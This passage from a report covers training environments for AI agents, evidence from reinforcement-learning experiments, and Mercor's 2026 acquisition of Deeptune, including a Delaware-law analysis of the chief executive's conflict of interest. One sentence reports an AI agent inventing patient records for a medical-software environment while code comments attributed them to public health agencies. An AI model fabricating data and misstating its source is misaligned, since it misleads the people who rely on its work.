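| Corecraft | One simulated retailer with 23 tools | 1,000 tasks | GLM 4.6 | 25.4% to 36.8% |
| CUA-Gym | More than 80 web and desktop applications | 10,858 tasks | Qwen3.5, smaller version | 54.5% to 62.1% |
| CUA-Gym | The same | The same | Qwen3.5, larger version | 62.2% to 72.6% |
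| Spreadsheet-RL | Microsoft Excel | 5,928 tasks from an Excel forum | Qwen3-4B | 12.0% to 23.4% |

The systems' scores are not comparable because the tests differ. Pandya and colleagues used new tasks in their own applications and some new versions of date pickers and search filters. Mehta and colleagues used 150 tasks from the same simulated retailer. The CUA-Gym and Spreadsheet-RL figures come from outside benchmarks, OSWorld-Verified and SpreadsheetBench.

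Reinforcement learning also accounts for only part of the largest reported gains. In Echoverse, most of the gain came from imitating a stronger model's successful attempts. Reinforcement learning then added about nine points on 125 test tasks, or roughly 12 more tasks. In Spreadsheet-RL, better instructions and tools raised the score from 12.0% to 19.3% before any training, and reinforcement learning then added about four points. CUA-Gym is stronger evidence for reinforcement learning. Its smaller model also began by imitating successful attempts, but it still scored about 53% when reinforcement learning began.

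Corecraft's gain also comes from reinforcement learning, but the experiment cannot show why the environment worked. Mehta and colleagues credit its realism, varied tasks and expert rubrics. They did not train the same model on a simpler version of the retailer or with cheaper rubrics, and they list that comparison as future work. Surge AI has a commercial interest in the answer. Wang and colleagues ran each of their largest experiments only once because of the cost, so chance may explain part of those results.

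### Whether the skills carry over to real software

An agent that does well in a simulated workplace can still do badly in the real one. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) divides the possible differences between the two into what the agent observes, which actions work, how the software responds and what earns a reward. In the invoice example, the real workbook might contain hidden columns, or refuse an edit because a colleague has locked the file. The company using the agent might also care about something the verifier never tested.

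The most direct evidence comes from live websites. Pandya and colleagues trained their model only on simulations, then tested it on two collections of tasks on public sites. When the tests used a browser service that avoids most blocking of automated visitors, training raised the model's scores from 66.5% to 71.5% on one collection and from 40.5% to 43.4% on the other, much less than the 30 points it gained in the simulations. The comparison may be unfair to the method, because the public tasks mostly involve finding information, while the simulations taught work behind a login, such as paying bills and changing bookings.

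Copies of the software an agent will actually use seem to help more. When Pandya and colleagues added a simulated code-hosting site to an earlier training mix, the model's score on the real GitHub rose from 58.5% to 63.4%. In an earlier Microsoft project, *Fara-1.5* (2026), a model trained on replicas of four websites, including GitHub and Apple's, also improved on the live sites.

The quality of the copy also matters. For two websites, Pandya and colleagues trained one model on short, self-contained tasks and another on tasks in which early steps affected later ones. On the recipe site Allrecipes, the short tasks lowered the score on the live site from 80% to 75%, while the longer ones raised it to 85%. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the short tasks left the score at 48% and the longer ones raised it to 65%. The test had only a few dozen tasks, so the Allrecipes differences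 amount to a task or two each way. The Hugging Face result is more convincing, at about six tasks out of 37.

Training helps an agent less with software it hasn't practiced on. Aggarwal and colleagues trained a small model on a quarter of their 200 programs. Its average score on those programs rose from 16.7 to 24.2 out of 100, but its score on the rest rose only from 12.3 to 14.1. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) reports a similar pattern for web tasks: gains were largest on outside tests that resembled the training environments.

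Mehta and colleagues found broader benefits. After training on the computer-parts retailer, their model improved from 68.7% to 76.1% on a separate customer service benchmark, and from 18.8% to 25.6% on a test that included managing servers and grading coursework. All of these jobs involve checking dates and completing steps in the right order, so some general skill probably carried over. Their model was also far larger than the one Aggarwal and colleagues trained, which may have helped it generalise.

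On balance, the skills carry over, but the gains usually shrink as the software becomes less familiar. This gives a laboratory a reason to buy a simulated copy of the program it wants an agent to use. However, none of these experiments tested an agent on the kind of work Deeptune built its gyms for, such as using a company's live Salesforce or accounting system.

### Environments built by AI agents

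Deeptune's copies would be worth less if a laboratory could use an AI agent to make equally good ones. Aggarwal and colleagues have already automated much of the work for existing programs. They give a coding agent the name of a program, and it installs the software, finds realistic data and takes screenshots to prove that it works. A separate agent inspects the evidence and sends back a list of faults. The agents also keep shared notes, so a solution to one installation problem can speed up later installations.

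An expensive model writes and tests only about five tasks per program, and a cheaper model uses these as examples to write another 75. More than 12,000 tasks remained after filtering. With the examples, 88.9% of the cheaper model's tasks started correctly, compared with 55.2% without them.

This method needs software that is free to install and works without an online account. Only about 3,400 of the 16,600 programs that Aggarwal and colleagues catalogued met their conditions. Salesforce requires an account and Excel requires a licence, so the researchers would have to replace each with a free program of the same type. That leaves a possible market for a company that builds copies of commercial software.

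But AI agents are building those copies too. For CUA-Gym, agents made 94 web applications. One agent studied each product and wrote a design, another programmed it, and a third clicked through every control and reported faults. Agents also built the Echoverse applications under human supervision, starting from examples written by people. *MintAct* (2026) describes 3,348 generated environments with about 16,300 tasks. It calls the environments "forked", so many are probably variants of the same applications.

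Building an environment can cost very little. *daVinci-Env* (2026) puts the cost of building coding environments at $19.66 each and $891,000 in total, which implies about 45,000 environments. Testing and selecting the tasks cost another $576,000. The construction cost per environment is far below the $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain heard from people in the market, though coding is an easy case because programmers often write automated tests that can serve as verifiers.

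Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues against choosing training tasks by price. Mechanize, which also sells environments, assumes that a model will attempt each task 64 times, using 500,000 tokens (small pieces of text) per attempt. At $15 per million tokens, those attempts cost $480. If a laboratory uses the task in five training runs, it spends $2,400 on computing, so saving a few hundred dollars on a worse task makes little sense. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. With eight attempts per run, as in Echoverse, the total for five runs falls to $300, and the price of the task matters much more.

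Researchers also disagree about how much adding environments helps. Wang and colleagues found that going from 10 to 80 environments with the same amount of training data improved performance modestly, while doubling the data from 3,000 to 6,000 rollouts helped considerably more. Pandya and colleagues found that extra rollouts stopped improving performance on live websites somewhere between 6,400 and 20,000, while extra environments continued to help. The results may be compatible, since Wang and colleagues stopped at about the point where Pandya and colleagues' gains from extra rollouts levelled off. If so, a laboratory with plenty of computing power would get more from new environments than from further practice in the old ones.

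Automatic generation has probably reduced the value of copying an application's screens and basic functions by hand. The remaining difficulty is finding faults that neither the builder nor its AI agents notice. In one environment for medical software, an agent that checked its own work accepted the patient data as realistic. A different model read the code and found that the first agent had invented the records, despite code comments attributing them to public health agencies. Repairing an environment can also matter more than making new copies. Pandya and colleagues fixed the faults in their lodging site over two rounds and trained a model on each version. The model's score rose from 16.2% to 38.5%.

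## March to July 2026: Foody's investment and Mercor's purchase

Deeptune announced its $43 million Series A on 19 March 2026. Andreessen Horowitz led the round, joined by the venture firms Abstract Ventures, Inspired Capital and Seven Seven Six, which had led Deeptune's 2023 round. Lazarus (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz backs Deeptune’s $43M Series A*, also named three angel investors: Brendan Foody; Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI; and Yash Patil, chief executive of Applied Compute, a startup that trains AI agents for individual companies.

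All three angel investors worked for companies that might need training environments. Startups often welcome such investors, who can judge the product and may bring in customers. Foody's name did not stand out in March, when SiliconANGLE listed him beside Brown. In July Lazarus wrote that Foody had "quietly" helped fund Deeptune, but Fortune had already published his name in March. Readers could not have known then that he hoped to buy the company.

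Mascorro and Casado justified Andreessen Horowitz's investment by predicting that environments would turn training data "from a labor problem into an engineering and research problem", and increasingly into a matter of computing power. If they were right, Deeptune might eventually have taken work away from companies like Mercor, whose business is labour. Foody argued in July that the two businesses complement each other, because people still have to write the tasks and decide what counts as success. Mercor had a reason to want Deeptune under either view.

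Deeptune's Series A valuation and the size of Foody's investment and stake are not public. If the $43 million bought a quarter of the company, the valuation was $172 million, or about 17 times Deeptune's run rate. If it bought a tenth, the valuation was $430 million, and the same investment would have given Foody a stake only 40% as large.

### When the investors paid

Investors had put in most of the money by late February. On 24 February AlleyWatch (2026), a news site for New York startups, cited a regulatory filing showing that Deeptune had raised $42.2 million from nineteen investors. This was almost certainly the round Deeptune announced 23 days later, since the sums are nearly identical and startups often wait before announcing one.

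ZoomInfo's *How Much Did Deeptune Raise?* counts the two sums as separate rounds, for a total of $85.2 million. But ZoomInfo leaves out the 2023 round and still describes Deeptune as a dubbing company. A startup with 20 employees would probably have advertised the full amount if it had raised $85 million in a month.

A company that raises money privately in this way must file a notice called Form D within 15 days of first selling securities, according to the US securities regulator, the SEC (2026). If Deeptune filed on time, its first Series A investors probably committed their money in February.

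Foody may have been one of the nineteen. But a round can stay open for weeks, so he could also have joined later and supplied part of the remaining $800,000. That difference might just come from rounding up.

AlleyWatch also names Deeptune's second founder, Lukas Schmit, who is probably the colleague from Hebbia whom Lupo mentioned in 2024. It is unclear whether Schmit was still at Deeptune in 2026.

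### Foody's two explanations

Foody's two explanations for his investment appeared on the same day in July. In the Fortune interview, he told Lazarus that the chance to buy Deeptune was "in a lot of ways the main motivation".

Foody began Mercor's announcement by saying he had first met Lupo two years earlier, "long before we started talking about working together". He wrote that he had invested because he admired Lupo and Deeptune, and that this admiration was "ultimately why it felt obvious to bring our companies together".

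Both explanations could be true. A chief executive may want to buy a startup for the same reasons that he wants to own shares in it. But in the announcement the idea of a purchase comes after the investment, while in the interview it comes first and is largely the reason for the investment. Someone who read only the announcement would think that Foody had backed a promising startup and later realised that Mercor should own it.

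The interview is probably the better guide to Foody's motive. He had little reason to invent the claim that he invested with an acquisition in mind, because it made his personal stake in the deal more awkward. But it did make him look far-sighted, and he was speaking in hindsight, when it is easy to remember an investment as the first step in a plan. His phrase "in a lot of ways" also allows for other motives.

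Foody's description of himself as an "early investor" is harder to explain. Deeptune raised its first known money in early 2023, and his only known investment came three years later. He may have meant that a Series A is early in a company's life, or he may have also invested before it. AlleyWatch's total implies that Deeptune had previously raised about $6.1 million, while Deeptune's own figure in October 2025 was $5 million. Subtracting the $3.1 million raised in 2023 leaves $2 million to $3 million from investors whose names are not public. An earlier investment by Foody would fit the announcement better, but there is no direct evidence of one.

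It is also unclear whether Lupo or Andreessen Horowitz knew Foody's intentions. He may have wanted to buy Deeptune but told no one there. In that case, the other investors were buying into a company they expected to stay independent. If he did tell Lupo, talks about a sale may have overlapped with the Series A, and the other investors would have wanted to know.

Lupo gave no public hint of a sale. He told Lazarus in March that Deeptune was "probably the only early stage place" in New York for people who wanted to work on the most advanced AI. He planned to use the new money to expand the team.

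Lazarus wrote in July that the investment had given Foody "a front-row seat". This may overstate what Foody could see as a shareholder, because startups often give small investors little access to their accounts. He could have learned as much about the product from Mercor's own dealings with Deeptune.

### Mercor as a customer

By July, Foody personally owned part of Deeptune, and Mercor, the company he ran, was both its customer and its buyer. He cited the customer relationship in favour of the deal, writing that Mercor had seen the quality of Deeptune's work first-hand.

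This argument is reasonable because environments are hard to judge from a demonstration. Many faults appear only when agents attempt thousands of tasks. A company that had used Deeptune's software would know more about it than a buyer who had only seen a demonstration. It would also know whether Deeptune delivered on time and fixed faults quickly.

Neither the value of Mercor's orders nor the date of the first one is public. If Mercor was a customer before the Series A, Foody may have invested because the product had impressed his staff. If the orders came afterwards, Mercor began paying a company in which its chief executive already owned shares. That would raise more questions about his personal interest, although Mercor might have placed the same orders even if he had not invested.

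The orders also affect how much new revenue Mercor was buying. Suppose Mercor accounted for $2 million of Deeptune's $10 million run rate. After the purchase, that $2 million would move from one part of Mercor to another, and only the other $8 million would come from outside customers. Mercor would no longer pay Deeptune's profit margin on its own orders, but it would save less than $2 million because it would still have to pay Deeptune's engineers.

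### The announcement of 9 July

On 9 July Mercor announced the purchase without disclosing its terms. Lupo and the rest of the Deeptune team were to join Mercor in New York, where it opened an office in 2026. Deeptune had been recruiting since March, so more than 20 people may have moved.

Fenwick, the law firm that represented Deeptune, lists 18 people who worked on the sale, including specialists in employee pay, technology contracts, privacy, competition law and tax. That range is normal for the sale of a startup and is not evidence of the price. Even a quick sale with this much legal work usually takes several weeks, so the talks had probably begun by June.

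Lazarus and SiliconANGLE's *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (2026) described Mercor's acquisition of Deeptune as closed. The Next Web used both "is buying" and "has bought". Mercor itself announced that it "will acquire" Deeptune.

The difference may be more than loose wording, because a company purchase has two legal steps. The buyer and seller first sign a binding agreement, and at closing the buyer pays and takes ownership. Small companies can do both on the same day, but some deals must wait for approval from shareholders or competition authorities.

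Three news outlets treated the deal as done, but SiliconANGLE and The Next Web drew on Fortune's interview and Mercor's announcement, so Lazarus may be the only independent source for the closing. Lazarus had spoken to Foody and could have learned of it from him. However, Mercor wrote "will acquire" in a text it had time to prepare, which suggests the deal had not yet closed. In November Foody wrote that Mercor had "acquired Deeptune earlier this year", so the deal had closed by 10 November at the latest.

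If the deal had not closed by 9 July, Mercor's directors had time to review Foody's stake after the press drew attention to it. If it had closed, any review before Mercor took ownership must have happened in private.

The reports also give different gaps between Foody's investment and the purchase. Lazarus and The Next Web put it at three months, and SiliconANGLE at nearly four. The two announcements were 112 days apart, or three months and 20 days, so "nearly four months" is closer. But SiliconANGLE counted from the day Foody invested, and that date is not public. If he was one of the nineteen investors in the February filing, he invested at least 135 days, or about four and a half months, before the July announcement.

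The date of the first purchase talks would reveal more about Foody's plan, but it is not public either. If "working together" meant a purchase, the announcement places the talks long after he and Lupo met in about July 2024, but Foody could equally have meant Mercor's first order.

### What the price would have to cover

The best clue to the price is the $43 million Deeptune had just raised, most of which it probably still had when Mercor bought it. At the salaries Deeptune advertised in October 2025, 20 employees would have cost about $1.5 million between the two announcements. Computing and recruitment would have added to its spending, but customers were also paying it.

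Investors would have had little reason to sell the company for less than the cash it held. Andreessen Horowitz probably had a vote on the sale, because large Series A investors usually negotiate one. The price was therefore very likely above $43 million, although it could have been below the Series A valuation.

Mercor may have recovered some of the price by taking over Deeptune's cash. For example, if it paid $200 million for a company with $40 million in the bank, it would have paid a net $160 million for the software, contracts and staff. Buyers and sellers often adjust the price for cash, so readers would also need to know what any published figure included.

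The division of the price would depend on the rights attached to the Series A shares. Holders of preferred shares usually choose between two payments in a sale. They can use their first claim on the proceeds to take back what they invested, or they can give up that claim and take a percentage of the whole price. Suppose the Series A investors paid $43 million for 20% of Deeptune, a valuation of $215 million. Leaving aside any similar rights held by earlier investors, they would receive:

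| Sale price | Series A investors | Founders, staff and earlier investors |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $40 million | Nothing |
| $100 million | $43 million | $57 million |
| $215 million | $43 million | $172 million |
| $500 million | $100 million | $400 million |

At a sale price between $43 million and $215 million, the Series A investors only get their money back, so a higher price within that range benefits only the founders, staff and earlier investors. Above $215 million, the Series A investors make a profit by taking their 20% share instead.

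Some preferred shares let their holders take their money back and then also share in the rest. At a price of $100 million, that would raise the Series A investors' payment from $43 million to $54.4 million. Foody invested in the same round as Andreessen Horowitz, so he probably held the same kind of shares.

Mercor may also have reserved part of the price for Deeptune's staff. It was buying a team as well as software, and buyers often offer employees money or shares that they earn only if they stay for several years. If $50 million of a $200 million price took that form, the shareholders would have only $150 million to divide.

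### Cash or Mercor shares

A cash payment would have given Deeptune's investors a definite return and ended their involvement. A cash price of $200 million would also have used more than half of the $350 million that SiliconANGLE reports Mercor raised in its October 2025 round. This makes it plausible that Mercor paid at least partly in shares.

Any payment in shares would also have required the two companies to agree on what Mercor was worth. Its last completed round had valued it at $10 billion, but it was already in talks with investors at $20 billion. Shares worth $200 million would have been about 2% of Mercor at the lower valuation and about 1% at the higher one. When the new round went through at $20 billion in November, sellers who had received shares at the lower price would have held stock worth nearly $400 million.

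If Mercor paid in shares, Andreessen Horowitz probably became a Mercor shareholder. In November Foody named thirteen investors in Mercor's $750 million round, and they did not include Andreessen Horowitz or any of the other three funds in Deeptune's Series A. But the list was incomplete, and a fund that received its shares through the Deeptune purchase would not necessarily be named as an investor in that round.

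Foody may have received cash for his Deeptune shares, which would have given him a profit or loss within months of investing, or Mercor shares, which would have added to his already large stake in the company. Mercor could also have bought his Deeptune shares for no more than he had paid, or he could have given up his part of the proceeds.

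## The conflict-of-interest questions and the rules that apply

On 10 July 2026, the day after Mercor announced the purchase, The Next Web wrote that public reporting "has not established" whether any of Mercor's directors or outside investors had examined Foody's holding in Deeptune before the sale was completed. The Next Web did not report that directors had skipped a review or that Foody had broken a rule, and Mercor's board may have reviewed the holding in private.

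Nobody at Mercor seems to have answered publicly since. In the July announcement, Foody said that he had invested in Deeptune and that Mercor was its customer, but not how the company had handled either connection. His November post about Mercor's new funding mentioned the purchase again, but covered only what Deeptune builds and why Mercor wanted it. Mercor's investors do not appear to have commented either. Little can be inferred from this silence, because a private company has no general duty to tell the public what happens at its board meetings.

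Foody's investment and Mercor's purchase raise different legal issues. The purchase may have been a related-party transaction, a deal a company makes with someone who runs or owns part of it, or with a business in which that person has a stake. The investment, made months earlier, may have been a corporate opportunity, a business chance that an officer or director must offer to the company before taking it personally. Even if the board properly approved the purchase in July, that would not settle whether Foody should have invested.

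### Mercor's board and home state

In the United States, the duties of directors and officers depend mainly on the law of the state where the company is incorporated. Mercor is based in San Francisco but is very probably a Delaware corporation, like most startups backed by venture capital. Direct confirmation is hard to find. SiliconANGLE gives the company's legal name, Mercor.io Corp., but not its state of incorporation.

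If Mercor incorporated in California, the outcome would probably be similar. California's rule on directors with a material financial interest also depends on whether people without such an interest approved the transaction and whether its terms were reasonable.

It is also unclear who sits on Mercor's board. Gazetteer SF's *New troubles at Mercor* reports that Midha became chairman in October 2025, when he stepped down as chief operating officer. Mercor does not appear to name its other directors publicly. Chief executives and lead investors usually have seats, so Foody and someone from Benchmark or Felicis, the venture firms behind Mercor's larger rounds, probably do too.

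Those investors probably had no stake in Deeptune. None of the four funds named in Deeptune's Series A appears in Forge's list of the main investors in Mercor's rounds up to October 2025, though neither list is complete. Without one, a director from Benchmark, for example, would have had a buyer's ordinary interest in keeping the price down.

Midha is a less obvious case. He has known Foody since they were about 14, and a director can lack independence because of a friendship. In Delaware County Employees Retirement Fund v. Sanchez (2015), the Delaware Supreme Court doubted the independence of a director who had been the interested chairman's close friend for 50 years and depended on him for much of his income. In Beam v. Stewart (2004), the court held that ordinary friendship and moving in the same social circle were not enough to raise such doubt. Midha's position is somewhere between the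 two. Anonymous former employees told Gazetteer SF that relations between Foody and the other founders had cooled. If that is true, it would make Midha more independent.

They also described a company with weak internal rules. One said that until about October 2025 Mercor had no policies on expenses, payments, human resources "or, honestly, legal". In a case Forbes had also reported, Mercor's leaders accused an employee of embezzlement after he sent his father and brother hundreds of thousands of dollars in supposed bonuses. A former colleague said the father had done most of the work on the project, and that contractors had been paid informally for most of 2025.

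Mercor's spokesperson said that the founders had not known about the practice and that the company had built up its policies as it grew. The former colleague also said more formal systems were in place by late December, about six months before the Deeptune deal. The episode is a reason to ask whether Mercor had a procedure for conflicts of interest, but it does not show how the board handled Foody's conflict.

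### What Delaware law requires

Section 144 of Delaware's corporation law covers deals in which a director or officer has a personal interest. The state legislature rewrote it in March 2025, making such deals easier to protect from lawsuits. A court may no longer block a deal or award damages because of the insider's interest if disinterested directors or disinterested shareholders approved the deal, or if it was fair to the company.

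A disinterested director is a board member with no material personal stake in a deal and no tie that would compromise their judgement of it. Approval by such directors counts only if everyone on the board, or on the committee handling the deal, knows the material facts, which here would include Foody's holding and his part in starting and negotiating the purchase. Most of the disinterested directors must then vote in favour, in good faith and without gross negligence. If most directors have an interest in the deal, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve or recommend it.

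Mercor's directors almost certainly voted on the purchase, since boards rarely let management alone decide to acquire a company that has just raised $43 million. But their approval would not give the chief executive this protection if they voted without knowing that he was one of the sellers.

Mercor could instead have asked its shareholders to approve the deal. Foody's shares would not count, and a majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders would be enough if they knew the relevant facts and nobody coerced them. Shareholders can also ratify a deal after it has happened, so Mercor could still hold such a vote.

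Without either approval, Foody could still defend the purchase as fair. A court would ask whether the deal as a whole benefited Mercor, given the price. It would also consider how he had dealt with the company and whether Mercor could have got comparable terms from an unconnected seller. The new section 144 does not make a purchase unlawful merely because nobody reviewed the chief executive's stake. But Foody would have to justify the price and the negotiations in detail, which an informed vote would largely have spared him.

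In Rutledge v. Clearway Energy, a shareholder challenged the 2025 changes, arguing that the legislature had unconstitutionally stripped Delaware's business court, the Court of Chancery, of its power to grant remedies in such cases. The shareholder also objected to applying the new rules to earlier deals. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments in early 2026. The new rules therefore applied when Mercor bought Deeptune, although judges have had little time to interpret the rules' less precise terms.

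### When a stake is material, and who controls a company

A director's interest is material if one would reasonably expect it to impair the director's objectivity. A profit of $200,000 would influence many people, but it was small relative to Foody's wealth. Forbes valued each founder's fortune at $2.2 billion in October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Mercor’s $20 Billion Valuation Lifts Each Founder’s Estimated Wealth to $4.2 Billion* (2026). The profit would be about the same share of that fortune as $90 is of $1 million, so a court could reasonably find that the profit was not material.

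A stake of $10 million would be harder to dismiss. Foody might also not count as a disinterested director whatever the size of his stake, because the definition excludes anyone who is a party to the deal. If he signed the purchase agreement as a Deeptune shareholder, he was a party. The safest course would have been for him to disclose his holding, leave the room and not vote.

Stricter rules apply if the interested person controls the company. Under the 2025 changes, a controlling shareholder is someone with a majority of the votes or the right to choose a majority of the board. A person with at least one-third of the votes also qualifies if they manage the business and have power equivalent to a majority holder's.

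Foody held about 22% of Mercor, or 21% by the Forbes estimate that EconoTimes reported in November. If his votes match his shares, he has well under one-third of the votes. But founders often hold shares with extra votes, and Mercor's voting rights are not public.

The three founders together held roughly two-thirds of Mercor, and shareholders who act together under an agreement or understanding can count as a control group. Startup shareholders usually sign an agreement on who gets board seats, but it tends to bind investors as well, so it would be weak evidence that the founders acted together in running Mercor. The reported tension between them also makes that less likely.

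Even if Foody controlled Mercor, the requirements for this purchase would change only slightly. Board approval would have to come from a committee of disinterested directors, where an ordinary board vote might otherwise have been enough. A vote of disinterested shareholders or proof that the deal was fair would still be an alternative. Delaware now requires both committee approval and a shareholder vote only when a controller takes the company private.

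### Whether Foody should have offered the investment to Mercor

Delaware's main case on corporate opportunities is Guth v. Loft (1939). In the early 1930s, Charles Guth was president of Loft, which made sweets and ran shops with soda fountains. After an earlier Pepsi company had gone bankrupt, he bought into the business that owned the Pepsi recipe and trademark, then used Loft's money, staff and factory to build it up. The Delaware Supreme Court made him hand his Pepsi shares over to Loft.

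The court held that an officer may not personally take an opportunity if the company could afford it, the opportunity is in the company's line of business, the company has an interest in it or a reasonable expectation of getting it, and taking it would put the officer in conflict with the company.

Broz v. Cellular Information Systems (1996) had the opposite result. Robert Broz owned a mobile phone company and was an outside director of Cellular Information Systems (CIS). He bought a licence for part of Michigan through his own company. The seller had not offered it to CIS, which had recently come out of bankruptcy and was selling licences. Broz asked CIS's chief executive and some of its directors, who told him that CIS was not interested. The Delaware Supreme Court found that he had done nothing wrong. It held that directors need not always present an opportunity formally to the board,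 but that doing so gives them a kind of safe harbour.

Foody resembles Guth in some ways. Mercor could have afforded a small investment, having raised $350 million five months before Deeptune announced its round. Training environments were also close to Mercor's existing business, since its experts already wrote the tasks and grading criteria for them. And Foody was a full-time chief executive, whereas Broz was an outside director with a business of his own that everyone at CIS knew about.

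It is harder to say whether Mercor had an interest or expectation in the investment. Deeptune may have wanted Foody as an individual investor and refused money from his company. It sold to AI laboratories and could have hoped to sell to Mercor's rivals, which might have hesitated to buy from a business that Mercor partly owned. If the opportunity was open only to Foody, he would not have taken it from Mercor.

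Foody's statement to Lazarus that he invested largely because Mercor might buy Deeptune weakens that defence. An angel investor who simply likes a startup can argue that the investment was a private matter, but Foody tied his to Mercor's plans from the beginning. If he already expected Mercor to buy Deeptune, he also knew that he might end up as both a seller and the head of the buyer, which is the kind of conflict the Guth test is meant to address.

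Lazarus offered two descriptions of the investment, "relationship-building" and "a strategic hold". The first is more favourable to Foody, and it is plausible. Lupo may not have wanted to sell in March, and an investment from Foody could have kept the two companies close at no cost to Mercor. Foody would have lost his own money if Deeptune had failed. But if he was investing for Mercor's benefit, he could have asked the board first, or agreed to sell Mercor the shares at the price he paid.

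A company can give up its claim to certain business opportunities in advance, and many startups do. The model charter of the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), a US trade body, includes such a waiver, mainly so that investors can back several companies in the same field. The waiver covers investors and outside directors but not the company's employees. If Mercor used the standard wording, the waiver would not have covered its chief executive.

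The usual remedy is to make the insider give the profit to the company. The profit on a small investment would be trivial to Mercor, which is one reason a lawsuit over this point alone is unlikely.

### What Foody stood to gain from a higher price

None of the real figures are public, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose Mercor's chief executive invested $200,000 in Deeptune at a valuation of $200 million, which bought him 0.1% of the company. If Mercor then paid $400 million in cash for Deeptune, he would receive $400,000 for his shares, a profit of $200,000.

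For each $100 million that Mercor overpaid for Deeptune, Mercor's chief executive would have gained $100,000 on his Deeptune investment. But he also owned about 22% of Mercor, so his Mercor shares would have lost about $22 million in value, about 220 times what he gained.

A larger stake in Deeptune narrows the gap:

| Invented stake in Deeptune | Cost at a $200 million valuation | Proceeds from a $400 million sale | Gain from each extra $100 million | Loss through his Mercor shares |
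|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $200,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 | $22 million |
| 1% | $2 million | $4 million | $1 million | $22 million |
| 5% | $10 million | $20 million | $5 million | $22 million |
| 21.5% | $43 million | $86 million | $21.5 million | $22 million |

Foody would profit from Mercor overpaying for Deeptune only if he owned a larger share of Deeptune than of Mercor. At a $200 million valuation, even buying the entire $43 million round would not have given him a larger share. He was one of at least three angel investors in a round that also included four funds, so his share was almost certainly far smaller. An earlier investment could have added to it, but probably not enough to exceed his share of Mercor.

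The calculation assumes that Mercor's value falls by a dollar for every dollar it spends unwisely. Its cash does fall by that much, but investors negotiating a $20 billion valuation might not notice $100 million, or 0.5 percent. Foody would receive money from the sale, while his loss might never appear in the price of his shares. Even so, he would have had little reason to waste Mercor's money for $100,000.

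Paying in Mercor shares would also have created a conflict over their value. Forge lists the preferred shares Mercor sold in October 2025 at $713.77 each, and most of those it sold on 6 August 2026 at $1,272.25. If Mercor had valued its shares at the October price, Foody's $400,000 would have been worth about $713,000 at the August price, ignoring any difference in the shares' rights. The directors would have needed to check that the company was not undervaluing its shares. But Foody would again have lost far more as a Mercor shareholder than he gained.

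Forge also records a $23.7 million sale of preferred shares at $914.64 each on 15 July, six days after the Deeptune announcement. It does not identify the buyers, and nothing connects the sale to Deeptune.

All of this concerns the price. Even at a sensible price, Foody could have had Mercor buy a company it didn't need because he wanted his own investment to succeed. Directors who knew about his investment could have asked whether Mercor should build the software itself, buy from another supplier or remain Deeptune's customer. The arithmetic also doesn't show whether the directors knew, or whether the investment should have gone to Mercor instead of Foody.

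### What counts in Foody's favour

Foody did not hide the investment. Fortune named him as an angel investor in March, four months before the purchase, so any Mercor director who read the coverage would have known about it. Delaware law does not require a formal presentation if the directors already know the material facts. But the investor list did not include the size of his stake or mention his hope of buying the company, and a director might not have read it.

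Foody probably did not set the price at which he invested. Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and a lead investor normally negotiates the valuation that everyone else pays. That makes a secret bargain between Foody and Lupo unlikely. Andreessen Horowitz's role is less reassuring in the July acquisition, because the firm was then among the sellers and wanted a high price. Mercor needed someone to bargain on its side, but its chief executive had a stake in both companies.

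Fenwick represented Deeptune, so the sellers had their own lawyers. Mercor presumably had lawyers too, but it is not known whether any advised the disinterested directors separately. For a stake of 0.1%, separate advice would have been excessive. A short disclosure in the board papers, a vote without Foody and a note in the minutes would have been proportionate, and Mercor may well have done that.

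### Tesla's purchase of SolarCity and Oracle's of NetSuite

Two much larger deals from 2016 show how Delaware courts treat an executive with a stake in both companies. Tesla agreed to buy SolarCity, a solar panel installer, for about $2.6 billion in Tesla shares. Elon Musk owned about 22% of each company, chaired SolarCity's board, and was a cousin of its two founders. Oracle agreed to buy the business software company NetSuite for $9.3 billion in cash. Oracle's founder, Larry Ellison, owned about 28% of Oracle and 40% of NetSuite.

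Of the three, only Ellison had a clear financial reason to want his company to overpay. For each extra $100 million in the price, he gained about $40 million and lost about $28 million, which left him about $12 million ahead. For Musk, the gain and loss from a higher price almost cancelled out.

Oracle took the stronger precautions. Ellison withdrew from the decision, and the board gave a committee of independent directors full power to negotiate or refuse the deal. Oracle also told its staff not to discuss the purchase with him. The deal also depended on NetSuite's outside shareholders accepting the offer, and one of the largest, the fund manager T. Rowe Price, refused because it thought the price was too low.

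Oracle shareholders sued anyway, claiming Oracle had overpaid. The Court of Chancery ruled for Ellison in 2023, finding that he had not controlled Oracle or its handling of the deal. The court therefore left the price to the directors' business judgement and did not require Ellison to prove it was fair. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the ruling in January 2025.

Tesla did not form a committee. Musk proposed the SolarCity purchase to the board more than once, spoke to Tesla's bankers and took part in discussions he should have stayed out of, although he did not vote on the final deal. Tesla made the purchase conditional on a vote by shareholders without a stake in SolarCity, and about 85% of the votes cast were in favour. Its directors also lowered the offer after their bankers found that SolarCity was short of cash.

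The other directors settled a shareholder lawsuit for $60 million, which insurers paid, but Musk went to trial. In 2022 the Court of Chancery criticised his involvement but found that Tesla had paid a fair price, and the Delaware Supreme Court agreed in 2023. Musk won, but a proper committee might have spared him years of litigation and an 11-day trial.

Both men would be in a safer position under the 2025 changes. Neither had one-third of the votes, so neither would count as a controlling shareholder unless he had the power to choose most of the board. Tesla's shareholder vote could also have protected the deal without a committee, provided the shareholders had been properly informed.

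A judge found Tesla's purchase fair despite a poor process, so the lack of a board review would not prove that Mercor paid too much. But Tesla was a listed company, and the court could examine its market price, public accounts and a vote by thousands of shareholders. Mercor and Deeptune had none of these, so a judge would have to rely more heavily on what the directors did.

The two cases are less relevant to Foody's decision to invest. Musk and Ellison had backed SolarCity and NetSuite for years before the purchases, and the lawsuits were about the price and the negotiations. Neither man had publicly described a recent personal investment as largely preparation for a purchase by his own company.

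### What Mercor's investors could find out

Large investors in a private company can negotiate for information in the contracts they sign when they buy shares, so they don't have to rely on press reports. These contracts are often based on the NVCA's model documents, which show what investors commonly ask for. Mercor's contracts are private and may differ.

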